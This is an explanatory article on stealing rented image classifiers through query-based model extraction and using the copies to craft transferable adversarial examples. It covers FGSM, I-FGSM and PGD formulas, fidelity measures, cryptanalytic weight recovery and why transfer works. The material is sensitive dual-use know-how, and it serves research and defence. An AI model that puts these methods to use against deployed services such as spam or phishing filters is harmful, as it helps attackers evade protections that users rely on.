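# How surrogate fidelity and architecture match affect adversarial transfer to a stolen model

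## What is an attack through a stolen copy, and how is its success measured?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might sort photographs of road signs by type, or emails into spam and legitimate mail. Companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out these models. A customer sends an input over the internet and receives a prediction, usually for a fee per query, but never sees the model's parameters, the numbers (often millions) that determine its behaviour. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that this arrangement gives some protection against theft but also provides a way to steal the model, because anyone with an account can collect its answers.

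An attack through a stolen copy combines model extraction with evasion. In model extraction, an attacker trains a copy of the rented model on its answers. In evasion, the attacker slightly alters an input so that the model misclassifies it, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Evasion is fairly easy for someone who has the model's parameters and much harder for someone who can only send queries. A stolen copy makes evasion easier for the second attacker, who can use the copy's parameters to craft adversarial examples and then submit them to the original.

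The model under attack is the victim, and the copy is the surrogate (many papers write "target" and "substitute"). An adversarial example transfers if the attacker crafted it on the surrogate and it also fools the victim. Whether an example transfers depends partly on the surrogate and partly on how the attacker crafts the example, and the effects of these two factors are easy to confuse.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists this method in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as one of several ways to evade a model without its parameters. The main alternative is to search on the victim itself by repeatedly changing an input slightly and observing how the output changes. NIST reports that recent versions of this search typically need under 1,000 queries, but the attacker must repeat it for every new input. Some extraction experiments use about 100,000 queries to build a surrogate.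 At 1,000 queries per input, searching on the victim would use that many after 100 inputs. Beyond that point the surrogate requires fewer queries overall, provided that its examples transfer reliably.

Researchers have used the method against at least one commercial product, Proofpoint's email filter. According to NIST, they trained a "shadow" model of the filter and used what they learned from it to get past the real one. That was a demonstration, but real criminals seem to use cruder methods. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, another team found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing anything from a model.

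### What the attacker has to work with

A white-box attacker knows everything about a model, and a black-box attacker can at most query it. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) but not the parameters. An attacker with a surrogate has white-box access to the copy but only black-box or grey-box access to the victim.

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, compared 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that the attackers in them differ widely in their resources and knowledge. Some have images from the same source as the victim's training data. Others have only related or unrelated images, and those with no images must synthesise their queries. Some know the victim's architecture and reuse it. The query budget, the number of inputs the attacker may send,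 ranges from under 100 to more than a million.

The victim's answers also vary in how much detail they give. A hard label is only the top class, such as "4" for a handwritten 4. A soft label is the full vector of class probabilities, perhaps 0.90 for 4, 0.08 for 9 and very little for the other digits. Surrogates differ too, in where their training starts. A network already trained on a large public image collection has a head start over one with random parameters, and 29 of the 47 papers do not mention which kind of surrogate they used.

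### How the attacker computes an adversarial example

The attacker needs a measure of how wrong a model is, and that measure is the loss. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy. If a model gives class y the probability p(y | x) on input x, then

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x).

A model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps them fixed and adjusts the input to raise it.

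The input gradient, written ∇L(x, y), shows which way to adjust the image. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network and requires the network's parameters. The attacker builds a surrogate because they have its parameters but not the victim's.

The change must also stay small. Most image experiments cap the change to each pixel at a perturbation budget, ε, which is a bound in the L∞ norm. Digital images usually store brightness in 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so researchers tend to write ε as a fraction of 255. For example, ε = 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to eight levels.

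Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each number in the gradient, so every pixel moves by the full ε, up if brightening it raises the loss and down if darkening it does. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change of at most ε per pixel could raise it more. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the method to work.

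Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Take a linear model with 3,072 inputs, the size of a 32-by-32 colour image, in which every weight has magnitude 0.01. With ε = 8/255, each pixel shifts the output by only about 0.0003, but FGSM chooses the signs so that all these shifts point the same way, and together they come to about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the output by less than 0.02. In general, the FGSM shift for a linear model is ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average weight magnitude, so it grows with the number of inputs even when ε is fixed. Random noise of the same size is therefore the natural baseline for any attack, because it disturbs the input by the same amount without using any knowledge of the model.

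One large step is crude, because the gradient changes as the input moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps and recomputed the gradient at each. This is iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM. Starting from x₀ = x, the attacker repeats

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ),

where α is a small step size, often ε divided by the number of steps. The clip function pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. In a later variant, momentum I-FGSM (MI-FGSM), the attacker accumulates the gradients from earlier steps and follows their combined direction, which makes the path steadier.

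Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that all of these methods try to solve the same optimisation problem, which is to find the change δ, within an allowed set S, that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible. FGSM tries to do this in one step. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a step, moves the result to the nearest point in the allowed set, and repeats. When the allowed set limits the change to each pixel, moving to the nearest allowed point is the same as clipping, so the practical difference from I-FGSM is that PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget and may restart from several.

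Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to do much better. But that conclusion applies to the model whose gradients the attack uses. An attacker with a surrogate wants to fool a different model, on which the methods can rank differently.

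So far the attacker only wants a wrong answer. To get a particular wrong answer, t, the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for the true class, and the one-step version becomes

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t)).

### What the scores count

Some scores describe the surrogate. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which it gives the true label. Fidelity, or agreement, is the share on which it gives the same label as the victim, whether or not that label is right. With f for the victim, g for the surrogate and N inputs,

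fidelity = (1/N) · Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)],

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they do not.

A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was measured on. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) reports two versions. Test agreement uses natural images that neither model has seen in training, so it measures how well the surrogate can stand in for the victim on its actual task. Random agreement uses 4,000 images drawn uniformly at random from all possible inputs, which look like television static. It measures how well the surrogate matches the victim across the whole input space, nearly all of which is meaningless to a person. On a ten-class task, a surrogate that has learned nothing scores about 10% on random agreement. *PRADA* computes test agreement as an F-score averaged over classes, which gives rare classes as much weight as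 common ones, so the figure is not quite the percentage of matching labels.

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples crafted on the surrogate that also succeed against the victim. Untargeted transfer succeeds when the victim gives any wrong label, while targeted transfer requires the specific wrong label the attacker chose, which is harder to achieve.

The same attack can have different transfer rates depending on which images are counted. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images and the victim misclassifies 400 of them. The untargeted transfer rate is 40% if all the images count. If the victim had already misclassified 50 of those 400 before they were altered, excluding those 50 gives 350 out of 950, or 37%. If only 600 of the altered images fooled the surrogate, and 330 of those also fooled the victim, the rate among those 600 is 55%.

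Published work uses each of these conventions. Oliynyk and colleagues' definition covers only examples that succeed on the surrogate. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), an extraction study with a budget of 150,000 queries, starts its untargeted attacks only from correctly classified images and divides the number of successes by all the examples it creates. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) is stricter, keeping an input only if every system in the comparison handled it correctly before the attack.

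*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 100 transfer attacks, measures success as the victim's error rate on the altered images. One victim, which had been trained on adversarial examples as a defence, misclassifies about 40% of images under each of FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. Because the rate barely changes between attacks, most of these errors are probably on images that this victim would misclassify even without an attack.

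### The experiments of Juuti and colleagues

*PRADA* is a few years old and its networks are tiny by current standards, but it remains unusually useful because Juuti and colleagues varied several properties of the surrogate within a single set-up. (The title refers to a defence that the same paper proposes, a detector for suspicious sequences of queries.)

The attacks targeted two kinds of victim model, both small convolutional networks. One classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images in ten classes. The other classifies German traffic signs from GTSRB, a collection of about 52,000 photographs in 43 classes. The MNIST victims were ten separately trained networks, each with about 486,000 parameters. Victim accuracy was 98% on digits and 95% on signs.

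The attacker starts with a few natural images that the victim did not train on, called seed samples, and has the victim label them. The main comparisons use ten per class, or 100 for MNIST. The attacker then trains a surrogate on these images, uses it to generate synthetic images near the existing ones, has the victim label those as well, and retrains the surrogate. In the basic method, from earlier work by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, the collection doubles each round, so ten rounds turn 100 images into 102,400. The budget for traffic signs was about 110,000 queries. The attacker knows the victim's architecture and copies it by default, which makes this a grey-box attack in NIST's terms.

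To measure transfer, Juuti and colleagues crafted adversarial examples from the seed samples, with ε = 64/255. For targeted transfer, they made nine versions of each image, each aimed at a different wrong class. A run with 100 MNIST seeds therefore yields 100 untargeted attempts and 900 targeted ones. The surrogate was trained on these seed images, which matters when comparing the transfer rates with those from studies that start from fresh test images.

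### One way of copying, four different scores

Before comparing surrogates, Juuti and colleagues checked how much the crafting method matters. They tested four ways of altering images under the same ε, using MNIST surrogates produced by the basic extraction method after all 102,400 queries. The iterative methods ran for 11 steps.

| How the attacker alters the image | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
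|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.5% (± 2.7) | 1.0% (± 0.4) |
| FGSM | 24.4% (± 5.9) | 8.3% (± 2.0) |
| I-FGSM | 57.4% (± 7.1) | 12.2% (± 2.3) |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% (± 8.4) | 17.0% (± 4.3) |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. The extraction is the same in every row, yet the untargeted rate more than doubles from FGSM to I-FGSM. A reader who saw only "24%" in one paper and "57%" in another might well conclude that the second team had stolen a better copy.

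The best method also depends on the goal, with I-FGSM leading on untargeted transfer and MI-FGSM on targeted transfer. The noise row provides a baseline for both. The victims misclassify 7.5% of digits with added noise, and the targeted rate is about what one would expect if those errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, so noise does not push the victim toward any particular class. Some of those errors may not be due to the noise, since the victims also misclassify about 2% of ordinary test digits.

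FGSM can also transfer better than I-FGSM, the reverse of the order in this table. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues crafted examples on ResNet-50, a common image network, and tested them on VGG-16, a different one, with ε = 16/255. FGSM fooled the victim on 54.6% of images, I-FGSM on 36.5%, and MI-FGSM on 57.9%. MEF, a more recent method that looks for regions where the loss stays high all around the example, reached 95.3%. I-FGSM succeeded 99.6% of the time on ResNet-50 itself, so Wang and colleagues describe it as overfitting, meaning that the extra steps exploit quirks of the surrogate that the victim does not share.

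Those extra steps plausibly helped on MNIST because a surrogate trained on the victim's answers, with the same architecture as the victim, shares more of its quirks than an unrelated network does. The two studies also used different images, victims and values of ε, so comparing them cannot confirm this explanation.

### When two rates are comparable

The size of ε matters at least as much as the method. A budget of 64/255 lets every pixel move a quarter of the way from black to white. That is very large for photographs but less extreme for MNIST, where the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this reason for using 0.25 on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments on photographs to 16/255 or less, where the change looks like faint noise at most. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial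 Transferability* (2025) reports that recent transfer studies have moved from 16/255 to 8/255 and even 4/255, because strong attacks now succeed fairly easily at 16/255. Juuti and colleagues chose 64/255 because it was the middle value in the earlier work they were building on. They used it to measure extraction and did not consider whether a person would notice the change.

A success rate is a poor way to compare surrogates when nearly every attack succeeds or nearly every attack fails. On traffic signs, the basic method already reached 100% untargeted transfer, so a better surrogate could not have raised it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that most attacks score close to 0% on targeted transfer at a perturbation limit of 4/255, and recommends 16/255 for targeted tests and 4/255 for untargeted ones.

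Researchers who study extraction have not settled on any such convention. Oliynyk and colleagues found 12 papers that gave transfer rates for stolen image classifiers, with values of ε from 0.01 to 0.9 and a mixture of FGSM, PGD and other methods. They concluded that the scores cannot rank the extraction methods, since a larger ε may raise a score by more than a better copy would. They also list *PRADA*, by Juuti and colleagues, as using FGSM, although nearly all its transfer rates come from iterative methods. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticizes tests of adversarial attacks in general for similar inconsistencies, and adds that computing effort differs too, because some attacks get extra restarts or a search for good settings and others do not.

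Two transfer rates can be used to compare two surrogates only if ε, the crafting method, the goal (untargeted or targeted) and the baseline are the same. The baseline includes both which images count and how often the victim errs on them without an attack. These conditions usually match within one experiment but not between papers, so a gap of 20 or 30 percentage points between two papers may have nothing to do with the surrogates.

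Even when the crafting method is the same, four properties of the theft might explain why one copy yields better attacks than another: how closely the surrogate agrees with the victim, how many queries the attacker sends and how well they are chosen, whether the victim returns soft labels or only hard ones, and whether the surrogate has the victim's architecture. The effects of these properties are hard to separate. For example, extra queries often raise agreement too, so varying only the query budget can't show whether agreement itself makes the adversarial examples transfer.

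## How does a faithful copy differ from an accurate one?

Several properties might make a copy useful for attacks. Agreement with the victim needs the most care, because two models can match in several senses. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorted extraction attacks by what the attacker tries to match, and later papers have largely kept its terms.

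The loosest goal is task accuracy, and the next is fidelity. In its general form, fidelity depends on a distribution D, from which the inputs come, and a similarity function S, which equals 1 when two outputs count as matching and 0 when they do not. With f for the victim and g for the surrogate, as before,

fidelity = Pr[ S(g(x), f(x)) = 1 ], for x drawn from D.

Jagielski and colleagues count two outputs as matching when their top labels are the same, which gives the agreement score defined earlier. A stricter similarity function S could also require the class probabilities to be close. The inputs drawn from D might be ordinary test images, random static or adversarially altered images.

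The strictest goal is functional equivalence, where g(x) = f(x) for every possible input. A functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity whatever D and S are.

An attacker can't recover the victim's exact weights from outputs alone, because many sets of weights compute the same function. Most of the networks in this research use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If an attacker doubles all the weights going into a ReLU unit, along with its bias (a constant that the unit adds), and halves the weights coming out, the network's outputs stay the same. Reordering the units in a layer or adding a unit that never switches on also leaves the outputs unchanged. This ambiguity doesn't hinder an attacker who is crafting adversarial examples, since networks that compute the same function also have the same input gradients.

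### Who wants which kind of copy

*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) links the choice between accuracy and fidelity to the attacker's motive. A thief who is trying to stop paying for the service wants an accurate copy, and is happy if it corrects some of the victim's errors. An attacker on reconnaissance is preparing another attack, against the victim's security or the privacy of its training data, and needs a copy that reproduces the victim's behavior, including its errors.

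An attacker planning evasion is doing reconnaissance, but fidelity on ordinary test images doesn't quite measure what they need. They will submit only altered images, so Jagielski and colleagues suggest that they should care about fidelity on perturbed inputs.

Agreement on perturbed inputs is an imperfect guide to transfer, because the attacker picks the inputs that the surrogate misclassifies. A surrogate could agree with the victim on most perturbed inputs but disagree on many of the ones the attacker picks.

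### How much agreement does accuracy guarantee?

Suppose that a victim is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs and a copy is right on 950. Let b be the number of inputs that both get wrong. The totals then fix everything else:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim right | 850 + b | 50 − b | 900 |
| Victim wrong | 100 − b | b | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The victim and the copy agree on an input when both are right or both give the same wrong label. Agreement is lowest when they make their errors on different inputs, which leaves 850 inputs, or 85%, where they agree. It is highest when all 50 of the copy's errors fall on inputs the victim also gets wrong, and both give the same wrong label each time. They then agree on 900 + 50 = 950 inputs, or 95%. If the copy errs on those same 50 inputs but always gives a different wrong label from the victim, agreement is 90%.

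If a victim and its copy have accuracies p and q, the fraction of inputs on which they agree lies between p + q − 1 and 1 − |p − q|, as long as p + q is at least 1. A copy that is more accurate than its victim therefore can't match it perfectly. The range narrows as the models make fewer errors. Two models that are both 99% accurate must agree on at least 98% of inputs, even if they work very differently inside.

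One victim in *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) was a small network that classified easy synthetic data with 100% accuracy. The attack recovered the weights of only 29 of its 56 hidden units, even ignoring differences in scale and sign, and got only about a third of the signs right. The rebuilt network still agreed with the victim on every evaluation input, because both were 100% accurate.

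On a harder task, where models make more errors, agreement can vary more for the same pair of accuracies. Jagielski and colleagues copied a victim that was 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using 4,000 queries and a training method that also learns from unlabelled images. The copy was 93.3% accurate and agreed with the victim on 94.0% of test images, where the counting argument allows anything from 89.0% to 97.5%. These figures imply that the copy also erred on more than half of the images that the victim got wrong. The copy may have learned to reproduce the victim's errors, or those images may be hard for any model. Agreement on ordinary images can't show which explanation is correct.

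### How close can training get?

A network starts training from random parameters and sees its training images in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness. They had a victim label Fashion-MNIST images, which are small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and trained surrogates on those labels while controlling the randomness. They ran each setting ten times and measured agreement on test images, on random static, and on adversarial examples crafted on the victim using FGSM with ε = 25/255.

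| Randomness shared with the victim | Test images | Adversarial examples | Random static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters and image order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Image order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting parameters only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

In the top row, the only remaining randomness comes from the graphics processor, which can add numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently. Those differences grow during training until the models disagree on 6% of test images. When two surrogates disagree on an image, at most one can match the victim. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set cannot expect to agree with the victim more than about 93.4% of the time. The base accuracy on these test images was about 90%.

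Most of the disagreement is on unusual images. On the half of the test set that is more typical by some measures, nearly all of the 90 models the team trained gave the same label as the victim.

The second column matters most for evasion, but its figures are not transfer rates. If the victim classifies an altered picture of a bag as a coat and the surrogate classifies it as a shirt, the picture has fooled both models but counts as a disagreement. An altered picture that fools neither model counts as an agreement. The examples were also crafted using the victim, whereas a real attacker can only craft them on the surrogate.

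Still, the table gives reason not to judge a copy by its test agreement, because two copies that look equally faithful on test images may be quite unequal on adversarial examples. Trained surrogates disagree with the original on about 1 in 15 test images and about 1 in 3 adversarial ones. Across the rows of the table, agreement varies by only 0.6 points on test images but by as much as 8 points on adversarial examples.

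The ceiling seems to hold beyond one small experiment. In *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (2025), Xiao, Hu and colleagues gave an existing extraction attack the victim's architecture, initial parameters, training images and optimiser settings, and it reached 94.25% fidelity on CIFAR images. They blame the ceiling on standard training, which aims to learn the task rather than reproduce a particular model. Their alternative estimates some of the victim's parameters and initialises the surrogate with them. This raised fidelity by up to 58%, but a gain that large is only possible when fidelity starts low, so it doesn't show that anyone can get much past 94%.

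### What theory says about the limits

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that functional equivalence can be out of reach even for small networks. Their construction uses three ReLU units to make a bump:

ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − c) − 2·ReLU(x − (a + c)/2).

This function is zero unless x lies between a and c. Combining such bumps for k different pixels gives a network that outputs zero everywhere except inside one small box. An attacker who doesn't know where the box is can only search for it. If each pixel has p possible values, the search takes about pᵏ queries in the worst case. For 8-bit images and k = 4, that is 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion queries, for a network with a dozen units in its first layer.

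This result matters less for evasion than it might seem. A copy that outputs zero everywhere would miss the box but match the target on all but one in 4.3 billion inputs. It would not be functionally equivalent to the target, but its fidelity would be close to perfect on almost any realistic distribution.

Jagielski and colleagues take another theorem, this one about fidelity itself, from earlier work on learnability. It shows that algorithms that learn from noisy averages over the data, including ordinary gradient descent, need exponentially more samples as depth grows to copy a deep network with random weights. But trained networks don't have random weights, and the Fashion-MNIST surrogates show that training can produce a mostly faithful copy.

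Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MER-Inspector*, put an upper limit on the disagreement between surrogate and victim. Their attacker has the victim's unlabelled training images, architecture, starting parameters and full output probabilities, with no query limit. For very wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their parameters during training, they show that with high probability the disagreement is at most the sum of three quantities. The first is the share of training images on which the surrogate favours the victim's label by less than a chosen margin. The second grows with the complexity of what the victim has learned, and the third shrinks as the number of images grows. Simpler victims should therefore be easier to copy. The bound does not prove that any disagreement must remain, but Zhang and colleagues expect some because the attacker lacks the true labels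 and can't reproduce the randomness of training.

### Recovering the function without training

An attacker can avoid the randomness of training by calculating the weights directly. Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer, which they call two-layer networks because there are two sets of weights. Such a network computes

O(x) = A₁ · ReLU(A₀x + b₀) + b₁,

where A₀ and A₁ contain the weights, b₀ and b₁ are the biases, and O(x) contains the logits, the raw class scores that the network would normally turn into probabilities. Each hidden unit is off on one side of a flat boundary in the input space and on at the other side. Away from these boundaries, the logits are an exactly linear function of the input. The attack works by studying how they bend at each boundary.

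The attacker starts by following the logits along a straight line through the input space. The graph of the logits consists of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a unit switches. Each unit switches exactly once along the line, unless the line is parallel to its boundary. To find a kink between two points, the attacker measures the slope at both, extends the two straight pieces until they meet, and queries the victim there. If the victim's output matches the predicted value, that point is the only kink between the two. Otherwise there are several, and the attacker searches a shorter stretch.

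At a kink only one unit changes state, so the change in slope depends on that unit alone. Suppose it has weights of 2 and −4 on the first two pixels and feeds into a logit with a weight of 3. Crossing the kink by changing the first pixel changes the slope by 3 × 2 = 6, and using the second pixel instead gives a change of 3 × 4 = 12. The attacker doesn't know the 3, but it cancels in the ratio, so the second weight must be twice the size of the first. Changing both pixels together changes the slope by 3 × |2 − 4| = 6. It would be 18 if the weights had the same sign, so they must be in the proportion 1 to −2. The attacker can then work out the bias, because the unit's input is zero at the kink.

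The attacker still doesn't know which side of the boundary is the "on" side, since (1, −2) and (−1, 2) describe the same boundary. To find out, they construct an input at which every hidden unit is off, then nudge it in a direction that affects only the unit in question. If the logits change, the nudge has turned the unit on. This requires the network to have more input values than hidden units, so that the attacker can change one unit at a time.

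Once the attacker knows the first layer, the logits are a linear function of the remaining weights, so the attacker can solve for those weights by least squares. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of weights in the first layer, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

On MNIST, copies of the smaller networks matched the victim on all 10,000 test images. Copies of larger networks matched less often because about one slope measurement in 10,000 was wrong. A single wrong weight also makes the unit's bias wrong, which affects every input. Jagielski and colleagues fixed most of this by keeping the recovered first-layer weights and training the remaining parameters on the victim's answers. In the worst case, a copy with 128 hidden units, this raised agreement from 80% to 99.75%.

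### Does an exact copy give perfect transfer?

Jagielski and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on these repaired copies with 20 steps of PGD, using ε = 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 (about 8/255) for CIFAR-10. Every example transferred, for networks with 50,000 to 400,000 parameters.

Any input that fools an equivalent copy also fools the victim, by definition. The copies were not quite equivalent, and the largest MNIST ones matched the victim on only 99.3% of test images. A bound from Biswas and colleagues suggests why that was close enough for adversarial examples to transfer. If every logit of the copy is within V of the victim's, the errors can shrink the top class's lead by at most 2V. So when one model's top class leads by more than 2V, the other model must choose the same class. An attacker with a nearly exact copy therefore only has to push each example slightly past the copy's decision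 boundary, and 20 steps of PGD usually push it a good deal further.

A trained copy gives no such guarantee. In Juuti and colleagues' experiments, the best untargeted transfer rate on MNIST was 57%, although their ε of 64/255 was two and a half times as large. The comparison is loose because the victim models had different architectures, but the larger ε should have favoured the trained copies.

The CIFAR-10 part of the result is weaker evidence because the victim models were only 29% to 46% accurate and would have misclassified more than half of the images without any attack. Jagielski and colleagues give no random-noise baseline for the transfer test and do not say whether the attack was targeted.

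The method also needs conditions that few real services meet. The attacker must know that the victim is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, be able to submit any numbers as inputs, and see the logits to 64-bit precision. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise to the outputs or returning only labels defeats the attack.

### Deeper networks

Later researchers, many of them cryptographers, have relaxed these conditions one at a time. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) explain that the problem attracts cryptographers because neural networks are structured like many ciphers. Both alternate linear steps, which contain the secret, with fixed nonlinear steps that everyone knows, so methods for recovering a secret key from chosen inputs can be adapted to recover weights.

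In a deeper network, kinks from every layer appear along the same line, and the attacker has to work out which layer each one belongs to. Attackers usually recover the first layer, use it to calculate the second layer's inputs, and continue inward, but small errors in one layer grow in the next.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) describe slow progress in *Navigating the Deep*. A 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network with 100,000 parameters, but finding the signs took time exponential in the number of units. A 2024 attack found the signs efficiently in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, but it started from the correct sizes of the weights. Liu and colleagues found that, in practice, nobody could reliably get past the third hidden layer, partly because attackers mistook kinks from deeper layers for kinks in the layer they were working on. By filtering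 these out, Liu and colleagues recovered networks with eight hidden layers from queries alone, though each layer had only eight units. With 16 units per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

Their results also show that an attacker can recover nearly all of a model's weights without recovering its function. They recovered over 99% of the weights that could affect the output, but the missing ones affected about a quarter of the inputs in the region they tested, which extended far beyond the range of real images.

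### Attacks that see only labels

An attacker who receives only hard labels cannot measure slopes, but can detect where the label changes, which is at the victim's decision boundary. This boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where it crosses a hidden unit's boundary. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can follow the decision boundary, look for the bends, and calculate the weights from its shape.

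Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) had already published a label-only attack in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, but its running time was exponential and its test networks had at most four hidden units. Carlini and colleagues tested their own label-only attack on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden units and 935,370 parameters. Their test was a proof of concept, because they attacked each layer assuming the earlier ones had been extracted perfectly, and took some quantities directly from the victim that a real attacker would need queries to estimate.

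In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo closed this gap for small networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep ReLU networks. Their main advance was a way to work out the signs from bends the attacker has already collected, without further queries. *Normal Alignment* (2026) proposes another efficient way to find the signs.

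The table compares the attacks that worked from queries alone.

| Attack | What the victim returns | Victim's hidden layers | Queries | Match with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Logits | One, with 16 to 512 units | 150,000 to 4.8 million | 99.3% to 100% of MNIST test images |
| Liu and colleagues | Logits | Eight, with 8 units each | 300 million to 930 million | Output within 0.04% on about three-quarters of the tested region |
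| Ito and colleagues | Labels only | Four or six, with 16 units each | 5 billion to 106 billion | 98.5% to 100% of random Gaussian inputs |

Even the label-only run with the fewest queries used about 50,000 times as many as the 100,000 or so that some attackers use to train a surrogate. Deeper networks may be even harder to copy. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), an earlier paper by Ito's team, examines units that are almost always on. The attacker has to see a unit switch to measure it directly, and the chance of this can fall exponentially with depth. The paper instead infers such a unit's weights from the layers after it.

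The victims in the table are all fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Image classifiers are more often convolutional. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), researchers extended exact extraction to some convolutional networks that year. But so far, only attackers who can see the raw outputs have extracted the common kind that uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch.

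Networks trained on harder data are also still difficult to copy faithfully. In October 2026, Biswas and colleagues reported rebuilding two CIFAR-10 networks with help that no real attacker would have, including access to the victims' gradients and weights. The copies agreed with their victims on only 56% and 58% of images, though copies made by training alone agreed less often.

Carlini, Liu, Ito, Biswas and their colleagues did not measure transfer in their experiments. They reported recovered weights, output error or agreement, so the evidence that exact copies produce reliable attacks still comes from the 2019 work on one-hidden-layer networks. Ito's copies would probably produce reliable attacks, because their weights closely matched the victim's. It is harder to predict whether Liu's would, because an attacker does not know in advance whether an adversarial example depends on one of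 the missing weights. Against larger victims, or with an ordinary query budget, the attacker still has to train a copy, which will disagree with the victim on some inputs.

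## Why would adversarial examples made on a copy fool the original?

Adversarial examples made on a trained copy often fool the victim, even though the two models don't always agree. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) offered an explanation that later theory builds on. They treat both models as roughly linear near the starting image and ask how much the copy's best perturbation raises the victim's loss.

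### From the surrogate's gradient to the victim's loss

Let v be the victim's input gradient at an image x, and s the surrogate's. If the attacker changes the image by a small amount δ, the victim's loss becomes approximately

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · v.

The dot product δ · v multiplies each pixel's change by the victim's gradient at that pixel and adds up the results.

The attacker can't see v, so they choose δ to raise the surrogate's loss, which rises by about δ · s. The algebra is simplest if the budget ε limits the overall length of the change (the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). Of all changes with length ε, the one that points straight along s raises the surrogate's loss the most:

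δ = ε · s / ‖s‖,

where ‖s‖ is the length of s. Putting this δ into the victim's loss gives

increase ≈ ε · (s · v) / ‖s‖ = ε · ‖v‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who had the victim's own gradient would get cos θ = 1 and an increase of ε‖v‖, the white-box maximum. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box increase that the attacker keeps by working from the surrogate.

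Suppose a victim model has two input values, a loss gradient of (3, 4) and ε = 0.1. The gradient's length is 5, so a white-box attack raises the loss by 0.1 × 5 = 0.50. An attacker using a surrogate with gradient (4, 3) would change the input by (0.08, 0.06), which raises the victim's loss by 0.08 × 3 + 0.06 × 4 = 0.48. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with the usual cap on each pixel.

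| Surrogate's gradient | Cosine with (3, 4) | Increase, length capped at 0.1 | Increase, each value capped at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | −0.50 | −0.70 |

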